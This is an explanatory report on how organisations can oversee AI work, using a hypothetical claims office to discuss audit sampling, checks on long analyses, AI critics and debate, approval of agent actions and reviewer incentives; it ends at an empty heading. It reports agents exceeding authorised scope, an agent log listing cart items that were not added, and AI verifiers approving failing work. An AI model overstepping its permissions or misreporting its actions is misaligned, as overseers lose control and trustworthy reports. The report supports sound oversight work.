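The researchers tested the rule on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, including originality and the strength of its evidence. They used these scores to predict the average score that human reviewers had given the paper. Predictions based only on the AI's scores were off by about 0.7 points on average. Adding the human judgment on one well-chosen aspect reduced the error to less than 0.55. For two GPT models, human judgments on two or three aspects were enough to predict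 the score as accurately as human judgments on all ten. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores were less accurate, it took four or five.

Choosing the aspects on which the AI and the reviewers were expected to disagree most gave worse predictions than the rule did. Choosing different aspects for each paper also gave worse predictions than using the same ones for all, probably because 3,400 papers were too few to learn a more complicated rule. An office with limited data might therefore do better to give its handlers a short, fixed list of questions.

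These results probably overstate how much work an organisation could save. The reviewers assessed the whole paper and wrote complete reviews, from which another language model extracted their judgments. Reviewers asked about only two or three aspects, such as originality, might read less of the paper and judge those aspects differently. The predictions were also scored against the reviewers' overall opinions, which may be wrong.

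### How many automated decisions to audit

Even with good routing, nobody reads the 8,000 claims on which the AI is confident before the letters go out, and 160 of those decisions are wrong. The office can audit a sample of them to see whether the number of errors is rising and whether the AI has developed a new kind of fault.

If a fault affects a share f of the automated claims, the chance that n random checks include at least one affected claim is

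1 − (1 − f)^n

A fault that affects 0.5% of the confident claims changes 40 decisions a month. With 300 checks, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.995^300, or 78%. The table gives the chance for other sample sizes and faults:

| Checks | Fault in 1% of claims | Fault in 0.5% | Fault in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 63% | 18% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
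| 600 | over 99% | 95% | 45% |

The office's auditor currently reworks 200 decisions a month, so in more than a third of months the office would miss a fault that affects 0.5% of decisions. If the fault persists, checking 300 decisions a month gives a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision within two months.

The number of checks matters much more than the share of decisions they cover. Three hundred checks are about as informative for an insurer with 800,000 automated claims a month as for one with 8,000. But the larger insurer has more reason to run extra checks, because a fault in 0.5% of its claims affects 4,000 customers a month.

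It also helps to spread the checks over the month. If a fault affects 0.5% of claims, an office making ten checks a day would take 20 days on average to come across the first affected claim. If it did all 300 checks at the end of the month, the same fault could continue for weeks before anyone had a chance to see it.

All of this assumes that the auditor recognises the fault. If they recognise it in only 70% of affected claims, the chance that 300 checks reveal a fault affecting 0.5% of claims falls from 78% to 65%. They also have to tell the new fault apart from the AI's ordinary errors. The AI is wrong on 2% of confident claims, so 300 checks turn up about six errors in a normal month. One or two more won't stand out in the total. The auditor might still notice the extra errors by recording what went wrong each time, for example that the AI misread a date on two invoices that use the same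 new form.

A sample of 300 gives only a rough estimate of the overall error rate. Six errors in 300 checks are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 4%. If the office investigated whenever an audit found 11 or more errors, it would investigate needlessly in about 4% of months while the error rate stayed at 2%. It would notice a doubling to 4% in about 65% of the months in which the higher rate persisted. Combining several months of audits gives a better estimate, but only if the AI and the mix of claims have stayed the same.

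### Spreading the checks over tasks

A single random sample will contain few claims of any rare type. If the office wants to know how accurate the AI is on each type, it has to decide how many checks each one gets. The best division depends on the importance of the task (w), the variance that remains after using the AI's prediction (A), and the cost of a check (c):

number of checks ∝ √(w × A / c)

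Remaining variance is how much the truth still varies from case to case after the office has made the best use of the AI's answer. If the AI is nearly always right about a type of claim, little variance remains, and a few checks give a precise estimate.

The square root arises because each extra check reduces the error by less than the one before. With n checks, the squared error of an estimate is on average A/n. One more check reduces this by about A/n², so the benefit per dollar is w × A / (c × n²). The office should keep giving the next check to the task with the highest benefit per dollar. The division is best when this benefit is equal for all tasks, and solving for n gives the rule. A task with four times the remaining variance therefore gets twice as many checks.

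Suppose the office divides 300 checks of equal cost between three types of claim and wants to estimate the AI's error rate for each. The remaining variance of a yes-or-no outcome with error rate p is p × (1 − p). The office considers precision nine times as important for emergency housing as for the other two:

| Type of claim | Importance | AI's error rate | √(w × A) | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
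| Household contents | 1 | 2% | 0.14 | 49 |
| Storm damage | 1 | 10% | 0.30 | 105 |
| Emergency housing | 9 | 2% | 0.42 | 146 |

If the office spread its checks evenly, it would need about 348, or 116 for each type, to reach the same weighted precision. The rule requires about 14% fewer checks.

The office doesn't know the remaining variance before it starts checking. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method for estimating it during checking. The method starts with three checks per task and makes a first estimate from them. It then gives each further check to the task with the highest estimated benefit per dollar, with a bonus for tasks that have had few checks. The bonus reduces the chance of neglecting a task because its first few checks happened to look good.

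In simulations with 100 tasks, the method needed 17.9% to 22.7% fewer checks than an even spread for the same precision. The researchers then tested it on a real survey of 68 questions, in which a language model had predicted the answers of more than 2,000 people. There the method saved only 2.5% to 4.5% of checks, and only at 2,000 checks or more. Below about 1,650 checks, or 24 per question, the even spread was more precise.

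This is partly because the survey left less room for improvement. With 2,000 checks, even a method that knew every question's remaining variance in advance would have had only about 9% less error than an even spread. The gains were larger when the researchers assigned the questions different importance and costs. In their most uneven scenarios, the method's error was up to 40% lower than with an even spread.

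The method's weakness with few checks came mainly from questions with two possible answers. If the first people asked happened to give nearly the same answer, the method underestimated the variance and moved on too early. This is a serious problem for audits, because errors are rare and each check has only two possible results, right or wrong. If a task has a 2% error rate, the first 20 checks will find no errors about two thirds of the time, so the task will seem to need no more checking.

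The square-root rule also has a different purpose from the search for new faults. Ye and colleagues aim for precise averages, and a rare fault may barely change an average. In the example, household contents claims get only 49 checks, which have a 22% chance of including at least one claim with a fault that affects 0.5% of those claims.

An office with 300 checks a month and a dozen types of claim has 25 checks per type, close to the point where an even spread stopped being better in the survey. It should probably start with an even spread and adjust it only for importance and cost, which it knows in advance. After several months of audits, it can also move checks towards the types with the most remaining variance, while keeping a minimum number for every type so that new faults have some chance of being found.

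## Supervising long analyses and AI agents

An auditor can rework a single claim because it is small and has one answer. AI systems also produce much larger work, such as a 60-page forecast with thousands of lines of code behind it. Some act as agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions such as running programs, changing records and sending messages. The supervisor often couldn't have produced such work and can't read all of it in the time available.

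Reading more of a long analysis would help less than one might expect. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into scientific manuscripts, and that training the reviewers helped little.

People are also poor judges of whether they have checked enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed those that didn't and were still highly confident. Some had only run generic checks, which produced no evidence about the defect. A manager who checks only that a forecast's charts load and its columns add up is relying on similarly generic checks.

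People can't reliably supervise an AI by following its account of its own work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of showing people the steps an agent had taken. The best display helped people find errors faster but hardly changed how often they correctly judged whether the answer was right, and people who missed an error were more confident than before. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

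### Six checks for a long analysis

A supervisor therefore needs checks that visibly fail when something is wrong. Each of the following catches some kinds of error and misses others:

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the question and the test of success first | An answer to the wrong question, or a question the data can't answer | Mistakes in carrying out the analysis, if they are too small to fail the test |
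| Reconcile totals with known figures | Missing or duplicated records, wrong units | Errors that cancel out or only move money between categories |
| Recompute a sample | Mistakes repeated across many records | Rare mistakes, and faulty steps later in the analysis |
| Trace key numbers to their sources | Invented, outdated or misquoted figures | Relevant facts that the analysis left out |
| Vary the assumptions | A conclusion that depends on one doubtful choice | Assumptions that nobody thought to vary |
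| Commission an independent second analysis | Poor methods and missing steps | Mistakes that both analysts make |

The supervisor should settle the question before seeing any results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants often changed their idea of a correct answer as they watched an agent work. A written test, such as a maximum error on past years, makes it harder to accept whatever the AI delivers.

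Tracing a number means checking the original record, not the AI's description of it. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' tasks, an agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two of them.

A second analyst should receive the question and the raw data but not the first result. This used to take a great deal of labor. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites a project that needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 social science papers. An AI can now do much of this work, but two AI analysts may make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a test in which nine AI judges made the same errors so often that their votes were worth about two independent ones.

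Choosing a second model from a different developer helps. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a checker of the same size but from another model family was as useful as a much stronger model on a broad knowledge test. On trivia questions, a stronger checker helped more.

A disagreement between two analyses doesn't show which is wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a project whose organisers claimed that a published result was incorrect, then withdrew the claim after discovering that their own reproduction had compared running times in different units. The supervisor should therefore find the step where the analyses diverge, rather than average their results or pick the more plausible one.

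No study has tested all six checks together. The closest evidence is *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced complete economic studies from four datasets. In half of the 200 main runs, the AI worked from start to finish without a person. In the other half, a person had to approve the research question, the method and the final paper, and the data preparation and calculations used fixed code instead of code written by the AI. Expert reviewers found critical failures in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the others.

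The difference was largest for an obscure dataset of population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. The AI had probably seen little about these registers in training, and an office's internal records are at least as obscure.

This experiment introduced human approvals and fixed code at the same time, though 80 further runs suggest that each helped. Some of the improvement may come from people rejecting bad papers rather than from the AI writing better ones. People at three checkpoints can stop a study that asks an unanswerable question, but they can't make up for data too weak to support its conclusion. Even with supervision, 35% of runs fell short of the reviewers' standard for claims about cause and effect.

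### Checking the yearly loss forecast

The hypothetical claims office asks an AI to forecast next year's losses. Last year the office paid 90,000 claims averaging $2,000 each, or $180 million in total. The AI forecasts $170 million.

Before the AI started, the director defined "losses" as the full cost of everything that happens next year, including claims that customers report late. She also required the method to forecast each of the past five years to within 10%, using only the records available at the time. It passed, though a method with a 5% error could also pass.

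The office then carries out the other five checks:

1. **Reconciling totals.** The AI's data for last year add up to $165 million, but the accounts show $180 million. The export left out December. The AI had assumed that costs would rise by 3%, so the corrected forecast is $180 million × 1.03 = $185.4 million.
2. **Recomputing a sample.** An auditor reworks 90 random claims from the original files and finds five storm claims that the AI had classified as ordinary water damage. This doesn't change the total. But after the AI re-sorts all the claims, storms account for $40 million of last year's losses instead of $30 million.
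3. **Tracing key numbers.** The 3% turns out to be a forecast for consumer prices in general. Nearly all the office's payments are for building repairs, and the same source expects those to cost 8% more. The forecast rises to $180 million × 1.08 = $194.4 million.
4. **Varying the assumptions.** If storms cause 50% more damage than last year, losses rise by another $21.6 million. The same increase in burglary claims, which cost $5 million last year, would add less than $3 million. The director should therefore spend her remaining time on the storm estimate.
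5. **Commissioning a second analysis.** Another analyst, who hasn't seen the first forecast, arrives at $204.1 million. The difference is that customers report about 5% of losses after the year's accounts have closed. The accounts don't include these claims either, so reconciling the totals couldn't have revealed the omission.

The forecast has risen by a fifth, and no single check found even half of that increase. Both analyses could still be wrong in the same way. If the office's main builder is about to close and the replacement charges more, neither analyst would know unless someone there told them.

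The sample of 90 has a 99% chance of including a mistake that affects 5% of claims. But if the AI had misread a single claim as $5 million, the sample would have only a one in a thousand chance of including it. Reconciling the totals or checking the ten largest claims by hand would probably reveal that error.

### Using AI to check AI

The simplest form of AI-assisted checking is a critic, a model that looks for faults in another system's work. Critics have become good at this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 research papers. Some of the criticisms came from the papers' original human reviewers and others from AI. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. About a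 quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

The comparison may make the AI look better than it is, because the researchers limited it to five criticisms per paper while human reviewers averaged nearly nine. The AI reviewers also had weaknesses that matter for long analyses, such as losing track of material spread across several files and exaggerating minor problems. Pairs of AI reviewers raised the same issue more often than pairs of humans did (21% compared with 3%), so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human one.

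A critic that is good at finding faults may still be bad at deciding whether work is acceptable. In *TeamBench* (2026), a test of cooperating AI agents, the agents that verified the work approved 49% of the work that should have failed. A claims office should therefore ask a critic for a list of specific problems that somebody can check, rather than a verdict.

The critic should also run the code where possible. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which AI-led teams were substantially worse than others at finding coding and data errors in published research. The paper's own system runs the analysis, compares the output with the published numbers and tries again when they differ, which can reveal errors that a single reading would miss.

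The timing of criticism matters too. *HeurekaBench* (2026) tested critics at two stages of a biological data analysis. Criticism of the finished analysis improved the poorer answers, but criticism of the initial plan could misdirect the agent. This result comes from two open models and may not apply to stronger ones.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Researchers proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone could recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates didn't help judges in early tests in 2022. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found a benefit when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but no consistent benefit otherwise.

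Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate about them and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

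Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the judges were still often wrong after the debate. They started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can correct a mistaken belief than that it makes people reliable judges. Weighted votes by several judges reached 65.3%.

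Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 points to 70.1%, but AI judges instructed to imitate particular kinds of people reached 78.5%.

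These methods may also work less well as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four games that simulate oversight. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in strength between overseer and AI, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen AI became stronger.

For now, a debate seems most useful for a single disputed point in an analysis. The claims office could have one AI argue that repair costs will rise by 3% and another that they will rise by 8%, then look up the evidence each one cites.

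The third method is to break a task into parts that a person can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that this helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole. In the experiments described earlier, an AI sometimes left out the part that mattered most, so a person should compare the list of parts with the original question.

Combining the parts can also go wrong. Suppose the office forecasts losses for each of its twelve branches separately, and each forecast is typically off by 10%. If the branches are equal in size and the errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically off by 10% / √12, or about 3%. But if all twelve forecasts rely on the same wrong figure for repair costs, the total can be off by the full 10%. Somebody has to check the shared assumptions themselves, because each branch forecast may look reasonable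 on its own.

### When work arrives faster than people can check it

AI can produce analyses much faster than people can check them thoroughly. This has already happened in software. Developers normally submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling completed pull requests per engineer by using AI.

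The company reached the target ten months later. By then, the total number of pull requests had roughly tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
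| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This may mean that much of the earlier human review had added little, or that AI review replaced it adequately. But this measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The study by He and colleagues also covered only one company, which gave its developers AI tools without a spending limit. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so AI's exact contribution to the doubling is uncertain. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

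Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or work with it. A person other than the submitter reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For developers who run many agents at once, the figure was below 30%. That group's figure was already about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can explain only part of the gap.

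Adding AI reviewers doesn't necessarily help the remaining human reviewers keep up. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for reviewing did not find keeping up any easier.

An organisation should therefore decide how much checking each kind of work needs before it orders more of that work. The claims office can make time for all six checks on a forecast that determines its yearly budget. For a weekly report on call volumes, reconciling the totals and tracing one or two numbers is probably enough. If nobody has time even for that, the office should question whether it needs the report.

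### Approving what an agent does

An analysis does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent acts by itself. The claims office might use one to request invoices, update records and pay customers. A person could approve every step, the agent's plan at the start, or only the actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

Requiring people to approve every step may be less safe than it seems, because they approve nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't a problem in itself.

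A better test is whether people stop dangerous commands. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The automated check caught 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers caught 6 that it had missed, so adding human review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point.

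Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and the experiment can't show how often the check blocks safe commands. Still, these weaknesses can't easily explain such a large gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

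Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan is a natural point to intervene because it shows how the agent has interpreted the task and is easy to change. But users may reject a plan only because they have changed their minds, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they catch faulty plans. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research in which taking part in planning did not lead users to trust an agent appropriately. Even with a good plan, the agent can make mistakes in carrying it out, such as paying the wrong customer.

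Experienced users seem to move from approving steps to watching the agent and intervening. Blockchain News reports that in a separate Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This may be because they give it harder tasks. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt more during complex work.

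Watching isn't enough when an action takes effect immediately, but the office can work out when requiring approval first is worth the cost. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, each approval takes 50 cents' worth of staff time, and people stop 14% of the harmful actions. The office then pays $0.50 / (0.001 × 0.14), or about $3,600, for each harmful action it stops. If people stopped half of them, it would pay $1,000. Approval is worthwhile only where a harmful action would likely do more damage than it costs to stop one, which excludes nearly everything the office can easily undo.

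People catch more requests that break their instructions if the request explains what the action will lead to. Emailing a spreadsheet to an approved auditor can look harmless by itself, even if earlier steps filled the spreadsheet with data the user had said not to share. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Those who saw only a short description of the next step approved 55% of the bad requests. Those who saw the exact details, the original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. This fell to 24.2% when the screen also connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, though this last improvement could be chance. Participants who saw the combined effect took about twice as long as those who saw only the short description,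 and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

Setting rules in advance reduces the number of requests only if the rules decide some actions without asking the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed each action blocked 60% of those seven, compared with 40% for people who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

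The main reason was that 81% of their rules required the assistant to ask, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. In a third group, an AI decided which actions needed approval. It referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Some participants may have wanted the extra help, since nearly everyone allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. But asking for approval doesn't limit an agent's authority if the person says yes whenever it asks.

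Several AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, so before an agent starts work, an organisation should restrict what the agent can do. The agent may not follow an instruction such as "ask before you pay anyone", so the payment software has to enforce that rule.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a workable arrangement. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone can undo them, then blocks the most dangerous, allows the harmless and sends the rest to a person. For the claims office, the rules might be:

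| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading the claim file, drafting a letter | Allowed |
| Paying an approved claim of up to $1,000 | Allowed, up to a daily total |
| Paying a larger claim, changing a customer's bank details | A person approves |
| Deleting claim records, sending customer data outside the office | Blocked |

The daily total matters because many small payments can do as much damage as one large one. The office can also move actions up the table by making them reversible. For example, the agent can archive records without asking if only a person can delete them, a month later.

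## Keeping reviewers effective as the AI improves

A handler who approves an agent's larger payments will find that nearly all of them are correct. As the AI improves, careful checks find errors less often, and approving without looking becomes more tempting. An office can therefore put its reviewers in the right place, send them the right cases, and still lose much of the benefit over time without anyone deciding to check less.

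### Why review decays

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Someone who reviews a 99% accurate AI is also looking for something that turns up once in 100 cases, though the miss rates may not be the same for claims files as for pictures. Margondai and colleagues also cite research showing that people monitoring a system that rarely fails get worse at it the longer they watch.

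Checking an AI's suggestion also takes more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions on a data-labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Some decline in checking is sensible, however. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should spend on each draft if they want to minimise total time, including the time that missed errors cost later:

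checking time = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Here q is the share of drafts that contain an error, κ the average time it takes to find an error when there is one, R the time it takes to fix it, and c the time lost if it is missed. Checking isn't worthwhile when q is below q†. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with if missed, so q† is about 0.85%. The reviewer should then spend about ten minutes on each draft if 6% of drafts contain an error, and less than one minute if 1% do.

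Reviewers check too little when they think the AI is better than it is. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes only 1% do. With the other numbers unchanged, the reviewer spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, and the organisation loses about 33 minutes per draft once it has dealt with the missed errors. A manager who sees only working time would think this reviewer was doing better than a careful one.

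Lijo tested whether AI reviewers check less when they expect fewer errors. When the reviewing model was told that errors were ten times rarer than they actually were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment is not direct evidence about human reviewers.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known experiment on people is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), and Sánchez describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

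| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions without using an AI, so the results show how people respond to advice they think comes from one. A good current system would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. The radiologists didn't rate the scans without suggestions, so the table can't show how many they would have got right alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a separate simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved unaided.

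Experience protected readers better against AI errors in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there in some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the difference between the two studies may not mean much.

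Over-reliance on automation is older than medical AI. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system misled them, even though they could have checked information that would have revealed the fault.

People don't always defer to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants followed wrong AI advice fairly rarely (9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other), and in both samples they more often rejected correct advice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the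 chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show that they would have caught its errors. Reviewers can therefore err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice, and an office that only warns its staff against trusting the AI may end up with more wrong overrides.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If a better AI makes people less careful, a worse one might lead to better decisions. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three AI systems, and those with AI were told how accurate it was. The table gives estimates for the last 32 applications.

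| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Nearly perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI were one point more accurate than those with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be chance. They also did better on a score that took their confidence into account, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant. More clearly, they spent longer on each application, while recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI. So the difference in time arose because the mediocre AI slowed people down, not because the better AI made them hurry.

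Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. The better system was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". Nobody can tell which of these differences made recruiters slow down.

His more important objection is that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always agreed with the 85% AI, but they were right only 74% of the time. Recruiters given the nearly perfect system rejected its advice about 15% of the time, even though the instructions described it as correct in more than 99% of cases. The 75% and 85% systems were prediction algorithms from before current language models, and the nearly perfect one passed on the known right answers, but the arithmetic applies to any AI. An employer who deliberately used the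 75% system might keep recruiters alert, but the AI would be ten points less accurate and the more attentive recruiters would add almost nothing to its accuracy.

### The price of attention

Employers could instead pay people to stay attentive. In a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school, the pay needed to keep a reviewer checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, according to an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

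The claims office shows why. Suppose that checking a claim properly costs a handler $2 worth of effort and gives a 50% chance of catching an error if there is one. The office can't see how hard anyone checks, so it pays a bonus for each claim that turns out to be right. A handler who checks properly is more likely to earn the bonus, but only in the rare cases where the AI is wrong. The effort pays off for the handler only if

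bonus ≥ $2 / (AI's error rate × 0.5)

The bonus has to be about $67 when the AI is wrong on 6% of claims, $400 when it is wrong on 1%, and $4,000 when it is wrong on 0.1%. The handler collects the bonus on nearly every claim because the AI is nearly always right, so at a 6% error rate the office would pay about $65 a claim for $2 worth of effort.

More complicated bonuses don't solve this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on whether the final answers are right, it has to grow without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. For a simple bonus, pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. For other rules, the proven minimum grows more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

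The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The employer can't observe effort.
- Reviewers know the AI's error rate and care only about money and effort.
- Pay can't be negative, so the employer can't fine anyone for a missed error.
- Checking never turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

The second assumption ignores professional pride and the fear of being fired, and software can partly reveal effort by recording which documents a handler opened. Both make the paradox less severe in practice. The last assumption, however, understates the problem because it makes reviewers look more useful than they are. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment could earn up to $20 for accuracy and still made the better AI's results worse.

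Paying handlers for errors caught, rather than for right answers, avoids the runaway cost. At a 6% error rate, paying $67 for each real error caught costs the office an average of $2 per claim. If the error rate falls to 1%, the reward has to rise to $400, but the average is still $2. The office has to decide whether catching an error is worth $400. It also has to deduct something for wrong overrides, or handlers will object to everything.

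Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to catch seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the real cases. If 2% of claims contain a seeded error and the handler earns $200 for each one they catch, checking properly is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $200 = $2 per claim, however accurate the AI is. The office also knows at once whether the handler has earned the money, while the truth about a real claim may take months to emerge. The paper supports the proposal with theory and simulated workers, so it can't show how real handlers would respond.

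### Other ways to keep people checking

A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer has to look at the case at least once. The evidence on whether this order improves performance is mixed. Seeing the AI's answer first hurt people's performance in Shi and colleagues' study but helped doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial. An office should therefore ask for a first judgment mainly in audits and on a random sample of other cases.

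The record also shows what the AI's answer changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes kept their rating of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output and changed only their confidence in it. The most common reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A reviewer can become more confident this way without looking at the case again.

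Reviewers also need time and authority to disagree. If approving a refusal takes one click but reversing it takes a form and a manager's signature, the office has created the same obstacle that stopped people from correcting errors in the experiment with 2,784 participants. The office should make the two choices about equally easy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding the AI shouldn't hurt reviewers' careers when their employer measures them by how much they process. This advice is sensible but doesn't come from a trial. Making the evidence easier to check probably helps too, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is hard to verify.

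Reviewers see errors more often when they are given fewer but harder cases. A claims handler who reviews everything meets an error in 6% of cases, compared with 22% for one who reviews only claims the AI is uncertain about. The evidence that this keeps reviewers effective is indirect. Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed fewer targets when targets were common, and people in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment spent more time on statements the AI was unsure about. However, reviewers who expect many errors may also overturn more correct answers, so the office should count both missed errors and overturned correct answers.

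### A test with 50 seeded errors

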